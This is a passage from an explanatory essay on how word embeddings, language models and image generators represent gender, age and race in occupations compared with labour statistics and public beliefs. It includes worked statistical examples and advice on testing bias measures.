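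That pattern should be compared with the relationship between an occupation's share of women and the average age of its workers. This relationship is probably weak across the workforce, since working men and women are about the same age on average. But a list of categories gives a rare job as much weight as a common one, so a correlation across the list could still match the facts.

The choice of words may also matter. In 2024 the team's female words included "girl" and the male words included "boy". Delecourt notes that people sometimes refer to women as girls. If writers do this more often than they call men boys, a gender axis built from these words will associate women with youth even when the writers give everyone's age correctly. "Chairman" is a different problem because the word itself is masculine.

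Reporting bias could also produce this association, as it could the one between wealth and femininity. If writers mention a woman's youth three times as often as a man's, and old age equally often for both, the embedding will associate words for youth with women even if men and women are equally old. The text result is therefore good evidence that writers associate women with youth, but it does not measure an age gap in years or show whether writers portray women as younger than men in the same job.

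### Women's share of pictures

The 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues compared gender in images, text, public opinion and labour statistics. The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each category and had three people look at each face and classify its gender. The resulting category scores ranged from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For text, the researchers measured how close each category was to female and male words in the Google News embedding. Across 2,986 categories, the image and text scores correlated at 0.5.

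For the 685 occupations with labour statistics, the average score was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the statistics and 0 in text. The first two convert into averages of 57.5% and 54% men, so the pictures under-represented women by 3.5 percentage points. The text score cannot be converted in this way. The researchers had stretched the embedding scores so that the most feminine category was at −1 and the most masculine at 1, which makes the zero point depend on two extreme words. If those words originally scored −0.30 and 0.20, a word equally close to men and women ends up at

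2 × (0 + 0.30) / 0.50 − 1 = 0.20

and looks masculine. They report that other ways of rescaling gave similar results, but even without rescaling, a zero need not mean an evenly split workforce, as the example of "journalist" showed.

They also asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected in each category. On average, the images were 0.025 more male than these answers and the text was 0.084 less male. The average for images was therefore closer to public opinion, although the text figure again depends on the rescaling.

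Image generators, which learn partly from online pictures, show similar patterns. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), 15.6% of the women and 29.8% of the men in professional images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram showed signs of ageing. Only four of 192 images of women showed greying hair. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women make up 48% of scientists in US labour statistics but only 1% to 18% of those in generated images, depending on the model. This gap is far larger than the average gap in Google's results, although "scientist" is a single, strongly stereotyped occupation.

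### Whether pictures change beliefs

In an experiment for the 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 423 Americans to use Google to find and upload pictures of occupations, find and upload written descriptions of occupations from Google News, or look up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 to 1.

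Participants who had looked for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from zero than the other two groups, or 3% of the scale's length. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which averaged −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. The picture group also associated men with science more strongly than the control group on an Implicit Association Test, both immediately and three days later, though the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

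Reading text about occupations had no detectable effect on participants' beliefs compared with looking up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. A photograph usually shows a doctor's sex, which a written description of the job may omit. An association found in an embedding trained on billions of words may therefore have little effect on someone who reads a few of them. The experiment provides evidence that pictures influence beliefs, but little evidence about the effects of years of reading.

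The age study repeated this design with 459 people. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded them and estimated the average age of people in each job. Their estimates were about two years lower than the control group's for the same occupation after they uploaded a picture of a woman, and more than half a year higher after they uploaded a picture of a man.

These two differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants chose which pictures to upload. Someone who already thought of mathematicians as young may have been more likely to pick a woman. If that were the whole explanation, the pictures would have sorted participants without changing anyone's mind, and the average guess across everyone who saw pictures would equal the control group's. With p as the share of uploads that showed women, the average difference is roughly

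−2p + 0.5(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 20%. In the 2024 study, about 42.5% of faces in Google's results for occupations were women. If the uploads were similar, the average guess fell by about 0.6 years, which choice alone cannot explain. The pictures probably did change beliefs, then, but the size of the effect on the gap between men and women remains uncertain.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that image searches widened the perceived age gap by 5.46 years, much more than the two differences combined, which add up to about 2.5 years. The larger figure may come from comparing guesses across occupations, in which case it would also reflect that pictures of women are more common for some jobs than for others.

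Participants recommended lower ideal hiring ages for occupations they saw as female-dominated than for those they saw as male-dominated. If employers think the same way, women may find it harder to get jobs as they grow older, and the workforce could come to resemble the online images.

### Résumés written and rated by ChatGPT

The researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names. They matched the names for popularity and ethnicity. Science News reports almost 17,300 résumés for each sex, or about 20 for each name and occupation. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men on average, had graduated more recently and had less work experience.

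Walsh describes this as algorithms amplifying the bias. The résumés differ from the census, but the 1.6-year gap is much smaller than the difference between the most common ages in the pictures. The model may have learned from text with a smaller gap, or post-training may have reduced a larger one. Reese points out that AI companies' secrecy about training makes the source nearly impossible to trace.

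ChatGPT then rated the résumés from 1 to 100 and gave the women lower scores. The lower scores follow partly from the first step, because a résumé with less experience would normally score lower regardless of the name on it. Older men received the highest ratings, but young men scored below young women, so the model did not rate men higher at every age.

With this pattern, the share of applicants who are young can determine which sex appears to have the advantage. Suppose older men score 85, older women 81, young women 80 and young men 77. If half the applicants of each sex are young, men average 81 and women 80.5. If two-thirds are young, men average 79.7 and women 80.3.

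*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested gender alone and found that ten of 13 models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.92 points, and two models showed no detectable preference. *BiasLab* (2026) found a weak preference for older workers across ten models but did not separate men from women. Giving current models résumés that differ only in the applicant's age and sex would show whether they still penalise older women.

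## Occupations in current language models: departures from both the workforce and the text

When ChatGPT's résumés differ from the census, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training text or post-training is the cause. OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to study because the institute publishes its training text and a copy of the model from each stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter version through four stages. Before any post-training, women already made up a larger share of the people the model wrote about than of the workforce, and post-training raised that share further.

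### Four stages of one model

The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on about 2.1 million requests with good answers. Next, preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The researchers had each version write short narratives about fictional workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the occupation and whether the person had attended university, but not their gender. A second language model classified the worker in each of the 9,600 narratives as a man or a woman. It was correct 90.5% of the time on other narratives, for which the prompt had stated the gender.

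The researchers picked the 15 occupations partly by looking at the base model's output, which could have inflated the lean towards women. But in nearly all of the 84 occupations they screened, the base model's share of women was higher than the share in the 2025 US labour statistics. The table shows how much each later stage raised the odds of a woman. The last column applies the change to an occupation that was half female in the base model's narratives.

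| Stage | Odds relative to base model | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Multiplying the odds by 3.14 adds 1.14 to the log-odds. That would roughly cancel the reporting bias in the earlier example, where writers mentioned each man three times as often as each woman.

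About three-quarters of the change in log-odds occurs between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, but the prompt also changes there. The base model had to continue a text that broke off after "The nurse is", while the later versions were instructed to write a narrative. Some of the 2.31 may therefore come from the prompt. The later versions all received the same prompt, but the differences between them are small and the intervals are wide.

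Occupation affects the odds that a person is a woman far more than training stage does. Those odds were over a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter, so tripling them for carpenters still leaves most carpenters male.

### Does the fine-tuning text explain the change?

The fine-tuning text contains 7.7% more female words than male ones (2.41 million versus 2.24 million), while most of its mentions of the 15 occupations lean male. The researchers conclude that neither pattern accounts for the rise in female characters, since the 1.08 ratio of female to male words is much smaller than an odds ratio of 2.31.

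That comparison assumes that the model was first trained on text with equal numbers of male and female words. Valentini and colleagues found that "he" is nearly 3.4 times as common as "she" in Wikipedia. If OLMo 3's pre-training text had a similar balance, the fine-tuning text would contain 3.6 times as many female words per male word as the pre-training text. The study counts words only in the fine-tuning text, so it cannot rule this out.

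A small set of examples can also influence a model without noticeably changing the totals. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand stories about working women among OLMo 3's 2.1 million examples could similarly influence its narratives while barely changing the word count. The 7.7% figure is evidence that the model does not simply copy the overall balance, but the fine-tuning text could still be the source.

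### From corpus to output in an earlier model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made the missing comparison for an earlier model, OLMo 7B. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the model's pre-training text, and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then generated over three million texts with three versions of the model.

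| Version of OLMo 7B | Women's share of output minus their share in Dolma |
|---|---|
| Base model | −8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +10.5 points |
| After preference training as well | +27.1 points |

The fine-tuning text leaned male here too, with 61% male words and 39% female words near occupations. But it leaned less male than Dolma, so it could still move the model towards women. Thaler and colleagues' scores imply that women's average share in Dolma was between 25% and 34%, which puts their share in the fine-tuned model's output between about 35% and 45%. The fine-tuning text's 39% falls inside that range, so the model may simply have copied that text's proportions.

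Preference training raised women's share above 50%, even though both the better and the worse answers in the training pairs leaned male. The better answers leaned male less, and this kind of training raises the probability of whatever distinguishes them from the worse ones. A small difference between the two can therefore move the model well past the balance in either.

The fall of 8.5 points in the base model is harder to interpret, because Thaler and colleagues measured text and output differently. In Dolma they counted words. In the output they counted whole texts and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose 27% of gendered words are female and each text contains two, drawn independently. Of the texts that remain, only

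0.27² / (0.27² + 0.73²) = 12%

are female, although the model has reproduced the 27% exactly. Real texts usually refer to the same person throughout, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the apparent amplification could come from this rule.

It is also unclear why this base model leaned male while OLMo 3's leaned female. The two models had different training texts, and recent web text may include writing by AI assistants. The prompts also differed, since OLMo 7B continued short openings such as "The engineer works", while the OLMo 3 prompt asked for a personal story and listed gender among the details to fill in.

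### Shift and exaggeration

A model's output can miss the labour statistics in two ways. A shift moves every occupation in the same direction, while exaggeration makes mostly female jobs more female and mostly male jobs more male. On the log-odds scale, both fit into one line:

log-odds in output = a + b × log-odds in workforce

Here a is the shift, and b is above 1 if the output exaggerates. The table applies a shift of a = 1.14, the size found in OLMo 3, and an invented value of b = 2 to three occupations.

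| Women in workforce | Shift only | Exaggeration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| 45% | 72% | 40% | 68% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

In the last column, women's average share is higher than in the workforce, but their share of the most male-dominated occupation is lower. So one study can find that a model overrepresents women, another can find that the same model exaggerates stereotypes, and both can be right.

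van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, used a similar split to audit four assistants: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. All four are now well behind the newest models. The researchers asked for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and generated 10,000 per occupation with each model, or 1,000 with DeepSeek. They compared the gender and race in these profiles with labour statistics for 2023.

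The results for gender follow an S-shaped curve. With the four models pooled, the fitted equation is

log-odds in output = −0.85 + 13.26 × (women's share of workforce − 0.36)

where 0.36 is women's share in the median occupation. An occupation with 20% women comes out at 5%, one with 50% at 73%, and one with 80% at 99%.

A model that matched the workforce would have a coefficient of roughly 4 to 5, not 1, because the equation uses the plain share on the right-hand side instead of its log-odds. Near the median occupation, for example, the matching value is 1 / (0.36 × 0.64) = 4.3. The pooled curve, with a coefficient of 13.26, is about three times as steep.

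van der Linden and colleagues also convert the coefficient into a "slope deviation" of +0.17, which they class as small. They do not spell out the conversion, but their values for women fit the average steepness of the curve across the range of occupations, minus 1. That number has a low ceiling. If women's share of the workforce runs from 5% to 90% and their share of the output runs all the way from 0% to 100%, the average steepness is 1/0.85 = 1.18 and the deviation is only 0.18. A value of +0.17 therefore means nearly the strongest exaggeration possible.

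The estimate of the shift is less reliable. At the median occupation, the pooled analysis shows 6.1 points too few women, but when the models are analyzed separately, three have 7 to 11 points too many and Gemini has 7.6 too few. These figures come from a regression that gives less weight to occupations far from the curve, which for Gemini probably include engineers (78% women in the output, 15% in the workforce) and software developers (85% and 20%).

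The researchers also published ordinary regressions. Their coefficients imply shifts towards women of 1 point in Gemini and about 10 points in the other three models, but with only 41 occupations, none of these shifts is clearly different from zero. The exaggeration is still clear in every model except Gemini, whose coefficient of 4.7 is close to the value for a perfect match. But Gemini's errors on individual occupations were huge, so a coefficient near that value does not mean that the output resembles the workforce.

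### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose 70% of the people in an occupation are women, and a model has learned this proportion exactly from text that reflects it exactly. If the model picks each character's gender at random with these probabilities, about 70% of its characters in that occupation will be women. If it always picks the likelier gender, all of them will be women, and in an occupation with 30% women, none will be. Always picking the likelier gender exaggerates both imbalances even though the model learned the correct proportions.

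Between these extremes is a setting called temperature. Before the software draws a word, it divides the log-odds by the temperature T:

log-odds used = learned log-odds / T

With temperature T = 1, the 70% is unchanged, but it rises to 77% at T = 0.7 and 99% at T = 0.2. If a single word determines the character's gender, lowering the temperature exaggerates the probabilities exactly as in the earlier formula, with b = 1/T. In the OLMo 3 study, lower temperatures produced more female characters, as expected if women were already more likely to be chosen in most of the occupations.

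The four audited models behaved almost as if they always picked the more likely gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%. The salaries they assigned also showed little variation. Across occupations with usable figures, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but the median gap was zero for three of the four models.

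But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the output had the opposite majority from the workforce, and in 20 of these the workforce was mostly male and the output mostly female. Women are 23% of chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Picking the likelier gender from accurate figures would have made every chef a man. A shift of 1.21 in log-odds would bring chefs to 50%, and a slightly larger shift would lead a model that picks the likelier gender to make them all women. A moderate shift can therefore have a large effect on occupations close enough to 50% to cross it, and hardly any on those far from it, such as carpenters.

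### Concentration from training itself

Temperature is not the only cause of concentration, because post-training can change the learned probabilities themselves. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, preference training can make the majority's favourite answer far more common than the majority itself. The reason is easiest to see in the idealised solution for two possible answers:

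new log-odds = old log-odds + (1/λ) × log [ share preferring A / share preferring B ]

λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier probabilities. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a story about a woman and λ is 0.1. The last term is then 10 × log(0.55/0.45) = 2.0, which would raise women's share of chefs from 23% to 69%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that raters have this preference. But a slight preference that applied to every occupation would produce a large shift across occupations.

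Raters may also prefer typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour answers to which the base model already gave a high probability, even among equally correct ones. If a rater's liking for an answer rises with the logarithm of its old probability, preference training multiplies the old log-odds by a number above 1, which exaggerates existing differences in probability. Supervised fine-tuning is less predictable and can make output either more or less varied than the target text.

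A model can state a proportion correctly but fail to reproduce it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small assistant to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%, although it could usually identify such distributions when asked. Changing the prompt or the sampling method removed at most 19% of the error across their tests, whereas further training lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%. So an assistant that writes mostly about female software developers may still give the right figure when asked what percentage of developers are women.

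More female characters are also not necessarily more varied ones. When prompts in the OLMo 3 study stated a character's gender, the base model's narratives about women varied more than those about men. After all the post-training stages, the narratives about women varied less, by about half a standard deviation.

### Black workers nearly disappear

The four audited models under-represented Black workers by 9 percentage points on average. In the median occupation, about 11% of American workers are Black, but their estimated share of the models' output in the pooled regression is 0.3%. The main exceptions were a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. A model with accurate figures would still produce this result if it always picked the most likely group, because a group with 11% of the workers is never the most likely.

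It would not explain why white workers, the largest group in most occupations, were under-represented by 31 points on average. Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. In Gemini's output, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic.

Part of the gap for white workers comes from how the statistics count people. A worker can be both white and Hispanic in the official figures, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of workers. The four average differences add up to −11 points, but the total would be about zero if both sources counted each person once. If most of the double-counted workers are white and Hispanic, a fairer estimate of the gap for white workers would be around 20 points. This correction would make little difference for Black workers, since relatively few Hispanic Americans identify as Black.

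### More women and the same stereotypes

Many apparent disagreements between studies come from tests that can detect only a shift or only exaggeration. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* used both kinds of measure. Ten assistants wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Men's average share was 14 to 29 percentage points below that in US labour statistics, depending on the model.

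The researchers then compared only the order of the occupations, not the percentages. On average, about 82% of pairs of occupations were in the same order in the stories as in people's stereotype ratings, compared with 78% for the labour statistics. The order can match even if the stories contain far too many women, because a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. The ratings matched the stories better for all ten models, which resembles Garg and colleagues' result for word embeddings. But the ratings again had the advantage of using the same words as the prompts, whereas the labour statistics combine some occupations that the ratings separate, such as "writer" and "author".

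The researchers attribute the large number of women to post-training, partly because 82% of the stories from GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, had male main characters. This is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL also learned from different text. Comparing the stages of OLMo gives better evidence, although the prompt also changed.

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models with ambiguous sentences that contained two occupations and a pronoun. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the occupation that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun's gender, and their choices were more extreme than both public perceptions and job statistics. This test cannot detect a general bias towards women, because a bias that is equally strong for doctors and nurses cancels out when the model chooses which of them "she"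 refers to.

The shift towards women varies by occupation, which a single number cannot show. In the persona audit, women were most over-represented in professional jobs such as engineer and biologist, while truck drivers and electricians became even more male. OLMo 7B showed a similar pattern. Women's share of engineering and architecture jobs rose from about 19% in Dolma to 70% in the final model's output, while their share of construction jobs rose only from about 13% to about 25%. In the OLMo 3 study, saying that a worker had attended university doubled the odds that the worker would be a woman. The shift seems to be strongest for educated workers.

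### Image generators lean towards men

Image generators tend to shift in the opposite direction. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial generators the same 75 requests for pictures of people at work.

| Type of occupation | Men in US workforce | Men in images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
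| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras describes this as exaggeration in both directions and reports fewer men than expected in stereotypically female jobs. But on average, all three groups have more men than in the workforce, so the main distortion is a shift towards men, with some exaggeration as well. The labour figures deserve some caution because language models looked them up, and Contreras works for the company that makes the testing software.

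*Newer Is Not Fairer* found a stronger shift in four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Women's share of the images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share in the labour statistics, and 26 to 46 points below in historically female jobs. Even in those jobs, 57.6% of the images showed men. The gap was smallest in the newest version and largest in the one before it.

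Two systems from the same company, OpenAI, can misrepresent the same workforce in opposite directions. GPT Image 1 drew men in 88% of Contreras's images for jobs without a gender stereotype, while GPT-4o made most of the main characters in its stories women. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of its images for stereotypically male jobs and 37.5% for stereotypically female ones. Contreras suggests that developers' choices explain such differences, perhaps including software that rewrites requests before they reach the generator.

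### What comes from the text

The ranking of occupations by women's share is the part of the output most likely to come from pre-training text. Women's share of each occupation in OLMo 7B's base output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, its pre-training corpus, and carpenters and mechanics remained mostly male at every stage of OLMo 3. The evidence is weaker for assistants, since Thaler and colleagues found only a moderate to low correlation between OLMo 7B's output and Dolma after post-training.

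Women's overall share is a much poorer guide to the text, because it changed with each stage of training while the pre-training text stayed the same. Near-total majorities do not show that the text was equally one-sided, since a model can produce them from a 70% share. The 1.6-year age gap in ChatGPT's résumés may not match the text either.

Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the similarities between their four models to shared training data. But developers also use similar post-training methods, and some train models on the output of other models, so these similarities cannot separate the effects of pre-training data from those of post-training. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same examples, with the genders swapped for the second copy, and then give both the same prompts. Any difference in how often they write about women would have to come from the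 fine-tuning examples, because both copies would share the same pre-training.

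## When an embedding can serve as evidence about society

Across the eight cases, embeddings and language models sometimes matched the facts, sometimes matched what people believe, and sometimes matched neither.

| What researchers measured | Benchmark | What the result followed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of music genres and gender of "journalist" | Survey of Americans, history of techno, newspaper staff | Belief, on thin evidence | Writers cover current musicians, and a score of zero does not mean half women |
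| Gender of occupation words | Labour statistics, stereotype ratings | Both, but belief more closely | Writers call ordinary workers "she" or "he", and people know who does which job |
| Links of wealth with femininity and education | Figures on earnings, wealth and schooling | Neither clearly for femininity, fact for education after 1950 | Luxury words such as "exquisite" help define the wealth axis |
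| Traits of Asians, and violence linked with Islam | Dates of events, student surveys | News events for Islam, belief in part for Asians | Newspapers report attacks and ignore people who did nothing |
| Prejudice against Black Americans by city | Attitude tests and surveys, segregation | Neither | Black names are rare where few Black people live |
| Colours, crashes and city locations | Colour ratings, crash counts, maps | Fact for locations, partly for colours, not for crashes | Location affects many other words, while writers skip the obvious and dwell on disasters |
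| Women's ages at work | US census | Not fact, possibly belief | Media attention favours young women, and writers may mention women's youth more |
| Gender of characters in language models' stories | Labour statistics, stereotype ratings, training text | Both for the order of jobs, neither for women's overall share | Post-training raised women's share |

### When text follows facts

A fact can show up in an embedding only if writers mention it often, as they do with a nurse's sex, or if it affects the words around a name, as a town's location does.

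Writers also need to report the fact at similar rates for all the items in the comparison, which they fail to do for plane and car crashes. A reporting bias that varies between items acts as noise. If it varies independently of the fact, the correlation between text and fact on a log scale is

r = S / √(S² + N²)

where S is the standard deviation of the true values and N is the standard deviation of the reporting bias. Suppose the log-odds of women's share have a standard deviation of 1.5 across a list of occupations. If the extra attention writers give to one sex varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, r is 0.95. If it varies by 1.5, r is only 0.71.

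### When text follows beliefs

The same formula helps explain when embeddings match surveys. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 online workers about 57 kinds of people, such as "doctor", "toddler", "senator" and "thug". The questions covered 17 dimensions, including gender, age, five ethnic groups, how good or powerful such people are, and how strongly they bring to mind institutions such as the family. They then compared the average answers with 12 publicly available embeddings, using various word lists and five published formulas, and added three older surveys as a check.

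Across all these combinations, the average correlation was 0.32. The choice of dimension mattered most. Embeddings matched beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race, whichever formula the researchers used. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, but nine of the 12 embeddings came first on at least one dimension. Word lists usually made little difference, but for gender, using the words from the survey's own scale instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

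Most of the difference in how well the embeddings did across dimensions came from how much the average ratings varied from one kind of person to another. The correlation between the two was 0.91. In the formula, S is now the spread of beliefs and N is the noise in the embedding. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is also 20, r is 0.71. If the noise stays the same but the standard deviation of beliefs is only 5 points, r falls to 0.24.

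The result for race may be weak because respondents saw little racial difference between, say, a dentist and a witness. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of strongly racialised but ungendered identities might have reversed the result. The weak result therefore does not show that writers hide their beliefs about race, or that embeddings are bad at detecting them.

Joseph and Morgan also examined single beliefs, such as how old people expect a "boy" to be. They checked whether the embedding put each word on the right side of other words that respondents had clearly rated higher or lower. It did so 74.9% of the time, though that figure is somewhat inflated because they had used the same survey to choose the best method for each dimension. The order was almost always right for the most extreme beliefs. Respondents guessed that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals were Black, the highest figures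 for any identity, and the embedding ranked both words perfectly on that dimension. It did much worse on "liberal", and the researchers could not explain why.

An average can be close to the end of a scale only if nearly everyone gives a similar answer, so this test cannot separate how strong a belief is from how widely people share it. Either way, embeddings are least reliable for mild or disputed associations, where a substitute for a survey would be most useful, and most reliable for associations that a researcher could probably have guessed.

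### The theory of meaning behind the method

Arseniev-Koehler traces the usual way of interpreting embeddings to structuralism, a roughly century-old theory of language. Structuralists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, not from the things it refers to. They also assume that a coherent, shared system lies behind people's inconsistent usage, and that one can study this system as if it were static. Critics dispute each assumption, and their objections partly apply to embeddings.

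People learn what a recession is from stock charts as well as from sentences containing the word, but a standard embedding learns only from text. In one experiment that Arseniev-Koehler describes, word2vec placed "apple" closest to words such as "pear" and "fruit", but a version that also learned from sounds placed it closest to "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew". A survey can therefore disagree with an embedding even when writers have no reporting bias, because respondents have also learned about the subject from sources other than text.

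Structuralists also emphasize opposites, as does anyone who builds an axis from "man" to "woman". On such an axis, a word can become more feminine only by becoming less masculine. Suppose "parent" has a cosine of 0.5 with both female and male words, and "granite" has a cosine of 0.05 with both. Both words score zero, although "parent" is closely related to gender and "granite" is unrelated to it. Arseniev-Koehler suggests that gender may fit a line between two poles unusually well. This would be another reason embeddings match surveys less well on race, which has more than two categories.

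Using a static embedding means assuming that each word has one coherent meaning, since "depression" the illness and "depression" the economic slump share a single vector. One study examined language models that give a word a different vector in each context, and found that a single vector per word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation in those vectors. Yet such models do only slightly better than static embeddings on many language tasks, and they also combine text from writers who may mean different things by the same word.

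To study change, researchers usually train a separate embedding for each period. Each one requires a lot of text, so the periods can't be short. Researchers can instead keep training one embedding on successively later documents, but then a word that disappears from the text for a few years will seem to have kept its meaning.

### Testing whether a society became less sexist

According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), the field has no agreed standard for the evidence a bias measure needs. The failures in the eight cases suggest what a careful researcher should do. For example, a researcher might want to use embeddings of books to test the claim that American society became less sexist during the twentieth century.

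The claim that a society became "less sexist" could mean that women got better jobs, that people became less prejudiced, or that authors stopped linking certain words with men. Even the last meaning covers several claims. Arseniev-Koehler describes a study by Jones and colleagues in which gender stereotypes about career, family, science and art mostly weakened over two centuries of books. In another study, Boutyline and colleagues found that effort became more associated with women, and intelligence with men, in American print media from 1930 to 2009. Both findings can be right, so the researcher has to say which association should have weakened, and in whose writing.

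The researcher should choose benchmarks for both facts and beliefs in advance. The benchmark for facts could be women's share of each occupation in each census. For beliefs, pollsters have repeated some questions for decades, such as whether people would vote for a woman as president, but these questions don't cover particular occupations. Ratings of how masculine people consider each job would be better for comparing words, if anyone collected them at the time. Without such ratings, the researcher can still compare the embedding with the workforce but cannot claim to have measured public opinion. The researcher should also write down in advance what result would count against the claim, because otherwise almost any break in the series can be matched to some event.

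**Test the benchmarks together.** If both exist, a regression can predict the change in each word's gender score from the changes in the workforce and in public opinion. The difficulty is that the two usually move together. When two predictors have a correlation of c, the number of words needed to estimate their separate effects with a given precision grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − c²)

Stereotype ratings and census shares have a correlation of roughly 0.8 in Garg and colleagues' data. At that correlation, researchers need 2.8 times as many words to separate the two as they would if the measures were uncorrelated. At 0.95, they need more than ten times as many. It is more efficient to look for jobs where the benchmarks disagree, such as those that women entered in large numbers while the public still thought of them as men's work.

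**A general shift is different from a narrowing gap.** Suppose the gender score for "engineer" rises from −0.20 in the 1950s to −0.10 in the 1990s, while the score for "nurse" rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Both scores have risen by 0.10, perhaps because the balance of male and female words in the corpus changed, and the gap between them is still 0.40. A researcher who looked only at "engineer" would conclude that stereotypes had weakened, and one who looked only at "nurse" would conclude that they had grown stronger. Weaker stereotypes about these jobs should bring the two scores closer together.

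Researchers need to **control for word frequency**. The balance of "he" and "she" in books can change over a century, and this could change the scores, as name frequency did in the cities that van Loon and colleagues compared. If a trend remains after the researcher shuffles each decade's text and retrains the embeddings, it is an artefact.

It helps to vary the word lists, because some contain the associations they are supposed to detect. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which had reused lists from earlier work. One list for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

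Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied so widely that the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. One of the lists consisted of words such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are about jobs and status as much as about women. A later reproduction, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), confirmed most of the findings.

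The researchers also suggest checking whether an axis separates the two word lists it was built from. They rank the whole vocabulary along the axis and measure how far apart the lists end up, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of female and male relatives scored 0.91. Lists of common Black and white American surnames scored 0.05 because both included names such as Harris and Robinson, so an axis built from those surnames could hardly detect anything about race.

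How the words are paired matters less than it might seem. Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling the pairs could change the results dramatically, but they were using a method that looks for the main direction among the differences. An axis made by averaging the differences stays the same, because

(woman − man) + (she − he) = (woman − he) + (she − man)

This holds as long as the researcher does not rescale each difference before averaging.

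Researchers can also adjust the axis with human ratings. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) did this for qualities such as size, danger and formality, and got markedly better predictions where word lists alone worked poorly. But a researcher who fits an axis to survey answers cannot then cite its agreement with those answers as evidence. Researchers studying text from 1950 also cannot collect new ratings from people of that time.

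Researchers can test a trend by retraining the embedding on subsamples of the corpus. Antoniak and Mimno, for example, trained 20 embeddings on resampled versions of each corpus. If the trend disappears in several of the retrained embeddings, a few books may have produced it. Stability is not enough, though, because the most stable embedding may fit the period poorly. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) found a trade-off in historical corpora between how stable embeddings are and how well they suit the old text, with its obsolete spellings and scanning errors.

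The last check is to read a random sample of each decade's sentences that use the job words near gendered ones. Some may condemn or deny a stereotype, which the embedding cannot capture. Others may come from profiles of the first woman in an engineering firm, which were written because such women were rare. If most of the new sentences are like these, the score's shift towards women does not show that authors treat women engineers as ordinary.

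If the gap between the jobs narrows and the narrowing passes all these checks, the researcher can say that the people who wrote these books linked the jobs with gender less than earlier writers did. The claim about society then depends on how well the scores followed the census or the survey, and it covers only the kind of sexism that those benchmarks measure.

### Language models in place of surveys

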